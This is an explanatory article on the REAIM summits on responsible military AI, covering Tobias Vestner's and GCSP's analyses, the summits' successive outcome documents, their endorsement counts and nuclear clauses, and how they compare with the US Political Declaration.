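# Tobias Vestner and the REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain

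## What are the REAIM summits, and what part have Vestner and GCSP played?

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are international conferences about how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). Ministers and officials attend them alongside company staff, academics and campaigners. The Netherlands and South Korea began the series in The Hague in 2023. Seoul hosted the second summit in 2024, and the third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Each produced a non-binding document that states could endorse. Tobias Vestner, who directs research and policy advice at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), has written about all three summits with two colleagues.

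### Why the summits began

Before 2023, diplomats' discussions of military AI were almost entirely about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). These weapons select and attack targets without further human action, although states have never agreed on a definition. The talks took place in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular types of weapon. The group has met since 2016 and decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In 2019 it produced eleven non-binding guiding principles, but it came little closer to the ban that several states wanted. Vestner and Juliette François-Blouin (2023) recount in *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* how this slow progress raised the question of moving the talks to a forum without the consensus rule.

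Some governments had meanwhile written principles of much wider scope for their own forces. In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five principles for both combat and non-combat functions: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable (*DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*). NATO followed with six in October 2021 (Merel Ekelhof, *Translating AI Ethical Principles into Practice*, 2022). This approach, called responsible AI (RAI), governs all military uses of AI, not only weapons, by principles such as lawfulness, human judgement, testing and accountability.

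The difference in scope matters because a treaty confined to LAWS would not cover systems that help commanders find targets and choose weapons but are not weapons and do not attack anything by themselves. Michael W. Meier (2022), in *Responsible AI and Legal Review of Weapons*, describes three such systems that the US Army tried out together in 2020. TITAN, a portable ground station, turns data from satellites and other sensors into targeting data. Prometheus searches those data for targets, and FIRESTORM matches each target to an available weapon and passes the options to a commander, who decides whether to attack. Together they cut the time from detecting a threat to choosing a weapon from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

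At the UN General Assembly in 2022, the Netherlands announced a summit on the broader subject of military AI. It then consulted states region by region, talked to industry, and brought fifty experts to a workshop in Amsterdam that autumn. According to the Dutch government, one of the main points from the workshop was that military AI extends beyond weapons to logistics, maintenance, decision support and early warning.

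### How a summit works

About 2,000 people attended the summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. The programme had a track 1, for talks between governments only, and a track 1.5, which mixed officials with outside experts, industry and civil society. Track 1.5 consisted of some 25 public panels organised by different institutions. Vestner and François-Blouin found that human-machine teaming and meaningful human control were the most discussed topics, and that speakers had moved on from defining principles to asking how engineers and officers could apply them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned whether responsible AI could prevent unethical military uses at all.

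In one interactive panel, *Prioritizing Humanitarian AI as part of "Responsible AI"*, Daphné Richemond-Barak and Larry Lewis put a series of statements to their audience, presented evidence, and collected reactions live through an online platform. Almost everyone agreed that AI can reduce civilian harm in war, but 60% rejected the statement that it can help to end conflicts and maintain peace. The presenters attributed the gap to having spent much of their time on the first claim and little on the second. The result is therefore better evidence of how a panel can influence its audience than of what experts in the field believe.

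The track 1 part was a closed meeting on the second day. Eighty states took part, many represented by ministers. The organisers had not invited Russia. At the meeting, governments announced the summit's outcome document, the Call to Action, which 57 states supported. Vestner and Simon Cleobury (2024) later wrote in *Putting the Second REAIM Summit into Context* that 57 states attended, which seems to confuse endorsement with attendance.

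The Netherlands and South Korea then organised regional workshops with the same two tracks in Singapore, Santiago, Istanbul and Nairobi, and one online for Europe and North America. Each began with sessions for experts from government, universities and civil society, and ended with a governments-only meeting on how the region should approach military AI. The Dutch government also set up a Global Commission (GC REAIM), a panel of experts with a two-year mandate to write guidance for states.

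| Summit | Dates | Hosts | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague | 15–16 February 2023 | Netherlands, with South Korea | About 2,000 people; 80 states in the closed meeting |
| Seoul | 9–10 September 2024 | South Korea, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom | More than 2,000 people from over 90 countries |
| A Coruña | 4–5 February 2026 | Spain | 85 states |

The Seoul figure comes from Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy whose editors attended. The A Coruña count comes from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. The later summits kept the basic format of open sessions plus a ministerial meeting. Kenya has announced that it will host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027 (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026, *AI in the Military Domain*).

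### Vestner, GCSP and the Geneva Process

Vestner works on security policy and international law. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Vestner, 2024), he has led GCSP's Security and Law Programme since September 2016 and its Research and Policy Advice Department since March 2022, and he holds law degrees from Lausanne and Geneva and a doctorate in international relations. GCSP's *Dr Tobias Vestner* also lists a visiting professorship at Sciences Po in Paris and an affiliation with Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. Just Security's *Tobias Vestner* mentions a fellowship at SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Europe, and service as a reserve legal adviser to the Swiss Armed Forces Staff.

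GCSP is an international foundation supported by the Swiss government. As of March 2024, its governing council had 54 member states. It trains officials, does research and organizes meetings. According to GCSP (2025), it grew out of a course that Switzerland created for government officials after the 1985 Geneva Summit.

GCSP's work on responsible AI predates the summits. Its *The Geneva Process on AI Principles* describes a programme of research and workshops on what the new military AI principles mean, how armed forces can apply them, and what they imply for international law. In June 2022, nineteen experts discussed the legal side, including representatives of NATO, the EU and the International Committee of the Red Cross. That November, twenty-five experts discussed the technical side, working through use cases to examine how principles translate into the design, development and use of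 a system. In December, two months before the summit in The Hague, GCSP and the Swiss mission to NATO presented the findings at a working breakfast at NATO. A Dutch diplomat was among the contributors.

The legal workshop led to the *Responsible AI Symposium*, a series of short articles that GCSP organised with Articles of War, the blog of the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point. In their introduction to the series, Vestner and Sean Watts (2022) asked how, and how far, policies on responsible AI relate to international law.

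Vestner's own answer, in *The Nexus between Responsible Military AI and International Law* (2022), starts from the point that the principles are policy and not law. A state can change its national policy whenever it likes. He nevertheless identifies six connections:

- The principles, and the measures that put them into effect, must comply with international law.
- They help states apply general rules, most of them older than AI, to particular systems.
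- They support implementation, because a system that is unreliable or easy to interfere with risks breaking the law of armed conflict.
- They can ask for more than the law does. A government that sees no legal duty of strict human control may still require an operator in the decision-making loop.
- They lead to state practice, which helps to clarify what existing rules mean.
- They may eventually shape new rules. If states come to regard their practice as legally required, a belief that lawyers call *opinio juris*, it can become customary law.

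In 2022 Vestner judged that neither the practice nor the belief had crystallised. His argument suggests why a lawyer might take a non-binding summit document seriously. It also suggests that any legal effect would have to come from what states do after endorsing the document. One of his premises, that the various sets of principles are relatively homogeneous, is open to dispute, since GCSP's page on the Geneva Process calls them "few, vague, and heterogenous". Both descriptions may be right at different levels of detail, because documents can share headings such as reliability without specifying what they require.

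Two of the other articles deal with who should make sure that forces follow the principles, and they largely agree. Ekelhof, who was working in the Pentagon's AI office, argues that no single ethical review, test or commander's check can ensure this, and that the work has to continue throughout a system's life and involve engineers, buyers, lawyers and users. Meier, a senior US Army lawyer, reaches the same conclusion about legal reviews of new weapons. They can help, but they happen at fixed points, lawyers are not ethicists, and systems such as FIRESTORM are never reviewed because they are not weapons.

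Unpredictability was a harder problem. Daniel Trusilo (2022), in *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense*, writes that a drone swarm can become more reliable as a whole while its individual drones become less predictable. Whether it satisfies a principle of reliability therefore depends on whether the assessor looks at the swarm or at each drone. Unpredictability also makes it hard to assign blame, as Chris Jenks (2022) discusses in *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC*. Commanders are criminally liable for violations that they knew or should have known about and could have stopped, but it is unclear what they should foresee when a system keeps learning after its legal review. Jenks considers extending liability to the people who test and buy such systems, if they should have foreseen the fault and failed to limit it. If nobody could have foreseen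 it, nobody would be criminally liable. The law already treats honest human error this way, and Jenks asks those who object to the same treatment for machines to explain the difference.

*Legal Implications of Bias Mitigation* (François-Blouin, 2022) examines how bias in AI systems can affect three rules of targeting: distinguishing civilians from combatants, keeping civilian harm proportionate, and taking precautions in attack. After the Hague summit, Richemond-Barak and Lewis also argued for building AI to protect civilians, a use they thought the summit had neglected by focusing on risks. Vestner returned to implementation in *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which proposes that armed forces regulate AI through rules of engagement, the orders that set when and how troops may use force.

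### Roles at the summits, and the published analysis

GCSP took part in at least two of the summits. At The Hague it organised a panel on drone swarms and the future of warfare, with Vestner among the seven participants. In Seoul it ran a workshop with the George C. Marshall Center on the convergence of AI with fields such as synthetic biology and neurotechnology. GCSP records no role in the regional workshops or at A Coruña, but its entries on the summits stop at 2024, so the lack of a record for A Coruña is only weak evidence that it played no part there. The evidence is clearer for the Global Commission (GC REAIM), whose *Responsible by Design* (2025) lists its commissioners, expert advisers, supporting institutions and outside commenters without naming Vestner or GCSP. However, the commissioner Nehal Bhuta had attended GCSP's legal workshop, and the adviser Ariel Conn had attended its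 technical one. Vestner and GCSP are therefore documented as analysts and conveners, with no evidence that they hosted a summit or drafted its outcome document.

In May 2024, GCSP also answered the UN Secretary-General's request for views on LAWS. GCSP's *Submission on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) warned that the technology for a weapon to track, select and engage a target without further human intervention already existed, although it was unclear, and unlikely, that any had been used fully autonomously. Its main concern was human control. States agree that control is necessary but disagree about what it means, and people under stress tend to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. A human who formally approves each strike may then have no real control, which the submission calls "nominal human control".

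On procedure, the submission proposed that the GGE first have the chance to recommend a binding treaty, with negotiations in the General Assembly as the likely next step if consensus failed. It also suggested that the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, hold an annual session on military AI or give the subject its own heading. GCSP names four experts behind the text, including Cleobury, the centre's head of arms control and disarmament, but not Vestner. Cleobury and Vestner repeated the idea about the First Committee that September in their preview of the Seoul summit.

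Vestner has co-written four articles on the summits and related diplomacy for Just Security, including that preview. The articles express the authors' own views, and GCSP adds a disclaimer saying so when it republishes them. The authors follow the summits closely, and they spoke to diplomats and organisers for the Seoul preview.

- March 2023: Vestner and François-Blouin took stock of The Hague and asked whether responsible AI could spread beyond the United States and NATO.
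- September 2024: Vestner and Cleobury previewed Seoul and placed the summits among the other diplomatic processes on military AI.
- February 2026: Vestner and Cleobury, in *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, previewed A Coruña and considered what the summits could still achieve with less American involvement.
- July 2026: Vestner and Cleobury reviewed the first UN exchanges on military AI, held in Geneva that June, and argued for a single UN process open to every state.

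## What do the summit documents ask of states, and what have they achieved?

Each summit's outcome document was more specific than the one before, but the most specific has the fewest endorsements. None is legally binding, sets a deadline, or requires states to report what they have done.

### The Call to Action

The Call to Action, which REAIM (2023) issued at the end of the summit in The Hague, has 25 points. The first sixteen mostly set out what the endorsing states believe. They accept, for example, that they cannot foresee all the effects of military AI, and that adopting it late may leave a state behind militarily, while adopting it too early, without enough testing, may cause accidental harm. Most of the requests are in the last nine points. States should do research and training, share good practices, and develop national frameworks, strategies and principles. Companies should promote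 responsible use, and researchers should propose practical solutions.

The wording is soft. Most of the requests begin with "invite", "encourage", "welcome" or "support". The endorsers' firmest promises are to "work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions, and to continue the dialogue. The request for national frameworks is a single sentence that doesn't specify what a framework should contain. The text doesn't mention legal reviews or nuclear weapons, and the word "weapon" doesn't appear in it, although weapons had dominated the diplomacy on military AI until then.

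A month later, Vestner and François-Blouin wrote in Just Security that the Call was relatively unspecific about measures and cautious in its commitments. But they considered it politically significant because a large group of states, including the United States and China, had officially taken up responsible AI, promised to keep it on the international agenda, and encouraged national efforts. Brazil, India and South Africa attended but did not endorse the Call. Vestner and Cleobury later explained in Just Security that the three supported the summit but were wary of building norms outside the UN.

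Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, criticised the commitments as weak. In *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024), it added that the documents from The Hague "fell woefully short" of calling for negotiations on new law. The documents do not call for such negotiations, but the Call would probably have lost some of its most important supporters if it had done so, since the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan all opposed a new binding instrument on LAWS.

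Armed forces already use AI to suggest targets, as Israel has done in Gaza and the United States in Iraq and Syria. The campaign's other argument is that if states want to define responsible use, they should be able to say whether these uses are acceptable. This argument is harder to answer, because no summit document contains a judgement on any actual use.

Stuart Russell raised a more basic doubt about whether responsible AI could prevent unethical uses at all. He later served on the Global Commission and helped to lead one of its workstreams, so he apparently thought the guidance worth improving. His participation does not answer the objection, because under all three documents each state decides for itself whether its use of AI is responsible, and nobody else checks.

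### The Blueprint for Action

In Seoul, REAIM (2024) set out 20 actions in three areas: the impact of AI on peace and security, the implementation of responsible AI, and future governance. The Blueprint has considerably more substance than the Call:

- It lists the uses that deserve most attention from policymakers: AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat, and AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations.
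- It contains six principles. Under one of them, responsibility can never pass to a machine. Another requires appropriate human involvement, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force.
- It encourages states to develop effective procedures for legal review.
- It includes a clause on human control over nuclear weapons.

The verb "commit" appears three times. Endorsers commit to discussing measures such as testing protocols and national oversight, to cooperating more on capacity-building, and to continuing the dialogue. None of these commitments requires a state to test any system.

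Vestner and Cleobury assessed the Blueprint before the summit, using a text that diplomats were already circulating. They thought it useful for getting first commitments from states to start acting at home and internationally, but noted that it did not call for negotiations on regulation or recommend a particular form of governance. By February 2026 they judged, again in Just Security, that the Blueprint had been an important step in building awareness but gave little detail on how to carry out its actions.

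Manoj Harjani had made the same criticism a year earlier in RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025). The Blueprint came without guidance, an institution or money. Harjani proposed that each co-host lead a working group, and that endorsing states pay to expand the Global Commission's mandate.

Encouraging states to develop procedures for legal reviews of weapons does little for a government that has no one to carry them out. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law, but it does not specify how. According to Harjani, only a few countries have the capacity to do these reviews. AI makes them even harder because it is a general-purpose technology, not a countable object like a missile.

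Brianna Rosen, in Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024), described the Blueprint's principles as the lowest common denominator. About 30 governments at the summit still did not endorse them. Rosen concluded that the idea of responsible AI remained contested, and that democracies took a more values-driven approach than authoritarian governments did.

States also gave more ordinary reasons for not endorsing. Yasmin Afina, in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), summarises five regional consultations that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, facilitated in 2025 for the summit organisers. Some states had no national policy on military AI and did not want to endorse anything before they had one. A few had first seen the text at the summit. Others needed approval from several ministries, or preferred to deliberate at the UN. Many states that had not endorsed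 the Blueprint kept coming to the consultations. Governments have an interest in sounding cooperative, but their continued attendance supports Afina's view that declining to endorse did not necessarily mean they were unwilling to engage.

Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR defended the slow pace, telling Rosen that moving too fast would put many countries off. Alexi Drew of the International Committee of the Red Cross replied, in effect, that companies were selling the systems being discussed just outside the doors.

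### The Global Commission's report and the Pathways to Action

The Global Commission published its report in September 2025. Its central idea is "responsibility by design": developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage, and also into the organisations that use it. GC REAIM made five core recommendations:

1. Base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law.
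2. Agree, at a legally binding level, that the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons stays under human control.
3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life, supported by training and rigorous testing.
4. Establish a permanent dialogue among states, industry and civil society, which could start from a yearly REAIM meeting.
5. Create a central network of experts to help states build knowledge and capacity.

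Vestner and Cleobury published their article on A Coruña in the week of the summit, so it gives their expectations and does not assess the final text. They considered the Commission's report a useful starting point. They expected the new outcome document to focus on implementation, because the organisers had recognised that the Blueprint was weak on it.

The Pathways to Action largely met that expectation. Of the 28 paragraphs that REAIM (2026) published, 21 are recommendations, and many are specific enough for a defence ministry to turn into a list of tasks:

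- Train personnel on a system before they use it in operations.
- Test systems for defined uses, and write testing requirements into procurement.
- Conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, means and methods of warfare.
- Keep audit trails, with a mechanism for reporting incidents.
- Appoint a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer.
- Consider arrangements for communicating with other states in a crisis.

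The recommendations are still voluntary. They ask states only to "consider" risk assessments and to share information where this is consistent with national security. They are also clearer about what states should do than about how to do it. The text gives no method for reviewing a system that keeps changing after approval, and no standard for how reliable a system must be before deployment. Nothing in it gives outsiders access to a state's audit trails.

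Harjani and Mei Ching Liu, in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), pointed out that the Pathways left out three of the Commission's five core recommendations: the nuclear agreement, the permanent dialogue and the expert network. They found the last two omissions unsurprising because new institutions cost money to run. Their count is fair but slightly strict, since the Pathways recommend regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts, which could do part of the network's work. HCSS, the Commission's secretariat, was more positive. Its *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026) cites the Pathways' reference to the Commission's report as evidence of a direct contribution, although in that passage the states only "take note" of the report and its recommendations.

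### Who endorsed the documents

| Document | States at the summit | First count of endorsers | Share | Later count | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action | 80 | 57 | 71% | 58 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action | 96 | 61 | 64% | 63 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action | 85 | 35 | 41% | 45 | No | No |

The counts vary because states can join late and people counted differently. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* (2023), the Dutch foreign minister spoke of more than 60 endorsements at the end of the first summit. The 57 in the table is Vestner and François-Blouin's figure from the following month. The figures for Seoul come from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024), and the later counts for the first two documents come from GC REAIM.

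Reuters reported, in a story carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, that 35 states had signed the Pathways on the day. Harjani and Liu counted 40 three weeks later. An undated list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names 45 states, about two thirds of them European. The list still lacks Brazil, India and South Africa, but it includes Austria, which favours a ban on LAWS and had not endorsed the Call.

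Harjani and Liu found the low number worrying, since endorsement indicates how far states are willing to accept limits on military AI. They suggested that the summit had lost momentum because it was delayed from 2025 and relations among the major powers had worsened. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible restrictions but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not. If these explanations are right, support fell partly because of politics, not just because of the text.

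### The nuclear clause

The Call contained nothing on nuclear weapons. Under the fifth action in REAIM's Blueprint, it is especially important that humans control and take part in every step critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use them. The press picked out this passage, and Fortune (2024) opened its report on the summit with it.

According to Vestner and Cleobury, the nuclear wording was China's main reason for not supporting the Blueprint. However, their preview of the Seoul summit had listed China among the 35 countries that negotiated and agreed on the text beforehand. China may have changed its mind, the text may have changed, or the earlier information may have been wrong. Fox News (2024) reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson gave no reason and pointed to China's own initiative on AI governance.

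China does not seem to reject the idea that humans should control nuclear decisions. Later in 2024, its leader and the US president agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Blueprint's wording is broader because it also covers the actions that inform such a decision, which could include early warning and intelligence analysis. China may have been willing to accept only the narrower version, but this is a guess.

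Some Latin American states objected for the opposite reason. In the consultations Afina describes, they said that a clause on how to control nuclear weapons could legitimise having them. Their region has established a nuclear-weapon-free zone and has long campaigned for prohibition. Representatives from other regions thought the summits should do more on the subject.

The Global Commission then recommended an agreement "at a legally binding level", but only on the decision to authorise use. However, the explanation under the recommendation allows states to make the commitment through national policy declarations, which a later government could normally withdraw.

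The Pathways do not mention nuclear weapons. Harjani and Liu say this is because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. In 2025 all of these states voted against or abstained on a General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. Their position explains why a binding agreement was unlikely, but not why the Blueprint's weaker clause disappeared, since the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan had reportedly all endorsed the Blueprint with the clause in it. The drafters may have dropped it to win China's support, which they did not get.

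### Have the documents changed anything?

Across their articles, Vestner and his co-authors describe how non-binding documents could matter. Summits raise awareness and help states reach a shared understanding. Norms develop from this understanding, and governments and companies turn them into national rules and industry standards. Binding agreements might eventually follow. If enough states adopt a norm, others start to follow, which scholars call a norm cascade.

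The summits' best-supported achievement is raising awareness of responsible AI in the military domain. Between 80 and 96 states took part in each summit, and many participants in the 2025 consultations said the summits had drawn attention to the subject and given them useful contact with industry.

States have made less progress toward a shared understanding. Afina found general agreement on complying with the law, managing a system throughout its life and building capacity, but states disagreed about what "responsible" means. Some wanted the discussions to focus on preventing AI from making armed forces more lethal, while others thought a responsible government has to develop military AI because of how wars are now fought. Participants also asked whether pressing a button counts as meaningful human involvement. In 2026 the Pathways still recommended developing shared understandings of what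 AI does in military applications.

No norm cascade has happened. Before A Coruña, Vestner and Cleobury wrote that one had become "even harder" to achieve because the United States had withdrawn its support and no other major military power was strongly engaged. Endorsements then fell, as their argument would predict. They still thought the summits could clarify norms and help participants absorb them, a more modest aim that does not depend on the number of signatures.

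There is some evidence that states are implementing the documents. States said in the consultations that both the Call and the Blueprint had informed their policies, strategies and Article 36 reviews. Many African strategies that address military AI were written or begun in 2024 and 2025, and participants credited the 2024 regional consultations for this. One state had set up a unit in its armed forces to ensure that military AI complies with the law of armed conflict.

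This evidence has weaknesses. It consists of governments' statements about themselves, mostly unattributed, from meetings that the summit organisers convened. Interest in AI was also growing everywhere at the time, so some of the strategies would probably have appeared anyway. Most importantly, the influence often ran the other way, since a number of states said they could endorse the documents because they already had a national policy. Spain, which hosted the third summit, took rules from another source. Its chief of defence staff said in a speech printed in Revista Española de Defensa's *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026) that Spain had adopted and expanded NATO's principles, which he described as mandatory for AI systems within the alliance.

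Soft rules might nevertheless work. Rosen argues that in drone warfare, policy guidance, rules of engagement and codes of conduct may have been more effective than law at maintaining ethical limits. But soldiers follow rules of engagement because their commanders enforce them, and no one enforces a summit document, so the comparison supports national implementation more than it supports the summits.

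Industry standards are the least developed step. Several states at the consultations expect to buy military AI from foreign companies, so the supplier's design choices and testing may matter more for them than any national strategy. They asked for international guidance on what companies should do. The Pathways leave this to future summit hosts, who are to work with industry to turn the principles into practical recommendations.

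## How do the summits relate to the US Political Declaration?

The United States launched its Political Declaration on military AI at the first summit. In 2023 and 2024, the declaration gave defence ministries more practical guidance than the summit documents did, and governments that endorsed it began working on it together in closed meetings. That work stopped after the US administration changed in 2025. The summits have since produced guidance of similar detail, but no comparable group of governments works on it between summits.

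### From twelve guidelines to ten measures

Bonnie Jenkins, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, presented the Declaration in The Hague on 16 February 2023. She described the American approach as "responsible speed", meaning that the United States wanted the benefits of military AI together with safe and lawful behaviour. *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, prints the full text of the first version, which had twelve guidelines.

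No other governments' endorsements had been announced by October 2023, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law. It quotes an official of Stop Killer Robots who called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine a treaty on autonomous weapons.

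The United States then revised the text to attract support, and 32 states had endorsed it by 1 November. Three weeks later there were 47, as Vergun (2023) reported in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*. The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has ten measures, down from twelve. The guideline on continuing discussions moved to a separate list of undertakings, and the one on human control over nuclear weapons was removed.

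In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Palayer and Bruun (2025) explain that some states thought the nuclear guideline would legitimise nuclear weapons. Latin American states later objected to the Blueprint for the same reason. The United States had dropped the guideline in 2023 to win endorsements, but the Blueprint presented in Seoul ten months later included a nuclear clause that closely follows its wording. China apparently withheld its support because of that clause.

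Several smaller changes also matter to anyone applying the text:

- States were originally to take "effective steps, such as legal reviews" to keep their use of AI lawful. The final version has "appropriate steps".
- The guideline on exercising appropriate care lost the words "including appropriate levels of human judgment".
- Development methods must now be auditable by a state's own "relevant defense personnel". The first version did not specify who should be able to audit them.
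- A line about applying the practices to exports disappeared.
- The final version added training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, and asked states to consider using AI to protect civilians.

Endorsing states make several commitments, none of them legally binding. They agree to implement the ten measures, announce their commitment publicly, and release "appropriate information" about what they have done. They also agree to support other efforts at responsible use, keep talking to each other, refine the measures, and promote them to other states.

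*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) comments on each of the declaration's measures. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the declaration. He and Jenks stress that it covers far more than weapons, including decision support, payroll and software that screens soldiers for promotion.

### Which text tells a defence ministry more?

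Vestner and François-Blouin judged in March 2023 that the Declaration was more specific and ambitious than the Call to Action, and they were clearly right. The difference between the Declaration and the Blueprint, which came out a year and a half later, is smaller.

| | Call to Action, 2023 | Political Declaration, final version, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | No mention | An example of the "appropriate steps" states should take | States are encouraged to develop effective procedures |
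| Human judgement over the use of force | Humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions | No direct requirement; users need training to make informed judgements | Appropriate human involvement, including measures on judgement and control |
| Testing | Warns against adopting AI without enough testing | Rigorous testing for defined uses, throughout a system's life | States commit to discussing testing protocols |
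| Firmest promise | Work to ensure human responsibility; continue the dialogue | Implement the measures | Discuss measures, cooperate and continue the dialogue |

The Declaration applies to all military AI, so it would cover systems such as FIRESTORM that weapons reviews miss. However, the relevant measure mentions legal reviews only as an example of an appropriate step. Steene and Jenks list training in the law of armed conflict and mechanisms for reporting violations as others, so a ministry could arguably follow the measure without reviewing anything. The Blueprint addresses review procedures directly, but only encourages states to develop them.

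The Blueprint goes further than the Declaration on human judgement. Vestner and François-Blouin listed appropriate human judgement among the Declaration's central ideas, but they were describing the February version. The final text refers to a responsible human chain of command and to training people so they can make "context-informed judgments" about using a system. None of its ten measures specifies how much human judgement each use of force requires, so a well-trained commander might still let a system select its own targets.

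On most other points, the Political Declaration is more precise about what a ministry should do. The ministry should define what each system is for, test it for that use, and monitor systems that keep learning so that critical safety features do not degrade. It should be able to respond when a system behaves in unintended ways, for example by switching it off. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems whose failure would have serious consequences. Steene and Jenks cite, as an example, a Pentagon directive that requires senior-level review of most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before they reach the troops.

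The Declaration nevertheless shares two weaknesses with the summit documents. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, note that critics faulted both the Declaration and the Call for failing to define responsible AI. They also argue that norms spread more easily when others can verify compliance, which military secrecy makes difficult. The Declaration's promise to release "appropriate information" is closer to a reporting duty than anything in the summit documents, but each state decides what is appropriate. The audit measure doesn't help outsiders verify compliance either, because it concerns only a state's own defence establishment, as Steene and Jenks confirm.

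The Declaration was at first more detailed than the summit documents, but the later Pathways to Action, which include audit trails and testing requirements, removed most of that difference. The Declaration's commitment is still firmer, because its endorsers say they "will" implement the measures.

### A closed forum beside an open one

In 2023 Vestner and François-Blouin wrote in Just Security that the relationship between the Call and the Declaration was "unclear". Neither document mentioned the other, and they saw the two as parallel initiatives that might reinforce each other. By September 2024 Vestner and Cleobury, also writing in Just Security, were calling the relationship "complementary". In their view, the Declaration was more concrete and operational, and governments could speak more openly in its closed meetings than at the UN or in public. The summits, they thought, could make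 the Declaration better known and build political agreement around responsible AI.

Between the two articles, the United States held the declaration's first plenary, behind closed doors, at the University of Maryland on 19 and 20 March 2024. The University of Maryland's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024) reports that 161 representatives from 60 countries took part, some online, and that 54 states had endorsed the declaration. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands explained how they were putting the principles into practice, and Pentagon staff presented a toolkit for responsible AI. Participants repeatedly raised the concern that biased data could lead a system to misidentify civilians.

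The endorsing states set up three working groups, which Palayer and Bruun describe:

- Assurance covered testing, safeguards against errors, and the ability of humans to override a system.
- Accountability covered training and clear documentation for the people who use a system.
- Oversight covered legal reviews, supervision by senior officials, and unintended bias.

Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States were to chair them, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Austria's role is notable because it supports a ban on LAWS. Israel is another state that endorsed the Declaration but neither the Call nor the Blueprint. DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on 'responsible AI'* (2024) lists it among the later endorsers. At the latest dated count, at the end of December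 2024, 58 states had endorsed the Declaration, about as many as had endorsed the Call.

"Complementary" was a fair description in 2024, since the two governments that had started the summits also reported on their own progress at the American plenary. What the working groups achieved is less clear. Public accounts describe their plans, and a UN side event that October advertised expert exchanges and capacity-building, but none of this shows that any state changed how it tests or buys systems. The groups also had only a short time to work, less than a year between the plenary and the change of administration.

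### The change in US policy

In February 2026, Vestner and Cleobury wrote in Just Security that the Declaration process had "stopped" with the new administration. In July they wrote that the United States had "suspended its efforts", a wording that leaves more room for it to return.

The first was a vote at the UN. The United States had supported a 2024 resolution on military AI sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, but it opposed the follow-up in 2025. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the First Committee approved the new text on 6 November; Vestner and Cleobury date the vote to October. On 1 December the General Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, list Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia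 as the other opponents.

On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued an AI strategy. In his memorandum, the secretary orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to put the latest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove obstacles, and tells staff that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". A new board can waive any requirement not set by statute. This seems to include the senior-level reviews that Steene and Jenks had offered as a model, because a departmental directive, not a statute, requires them, although the memorandum doesn't mention them.

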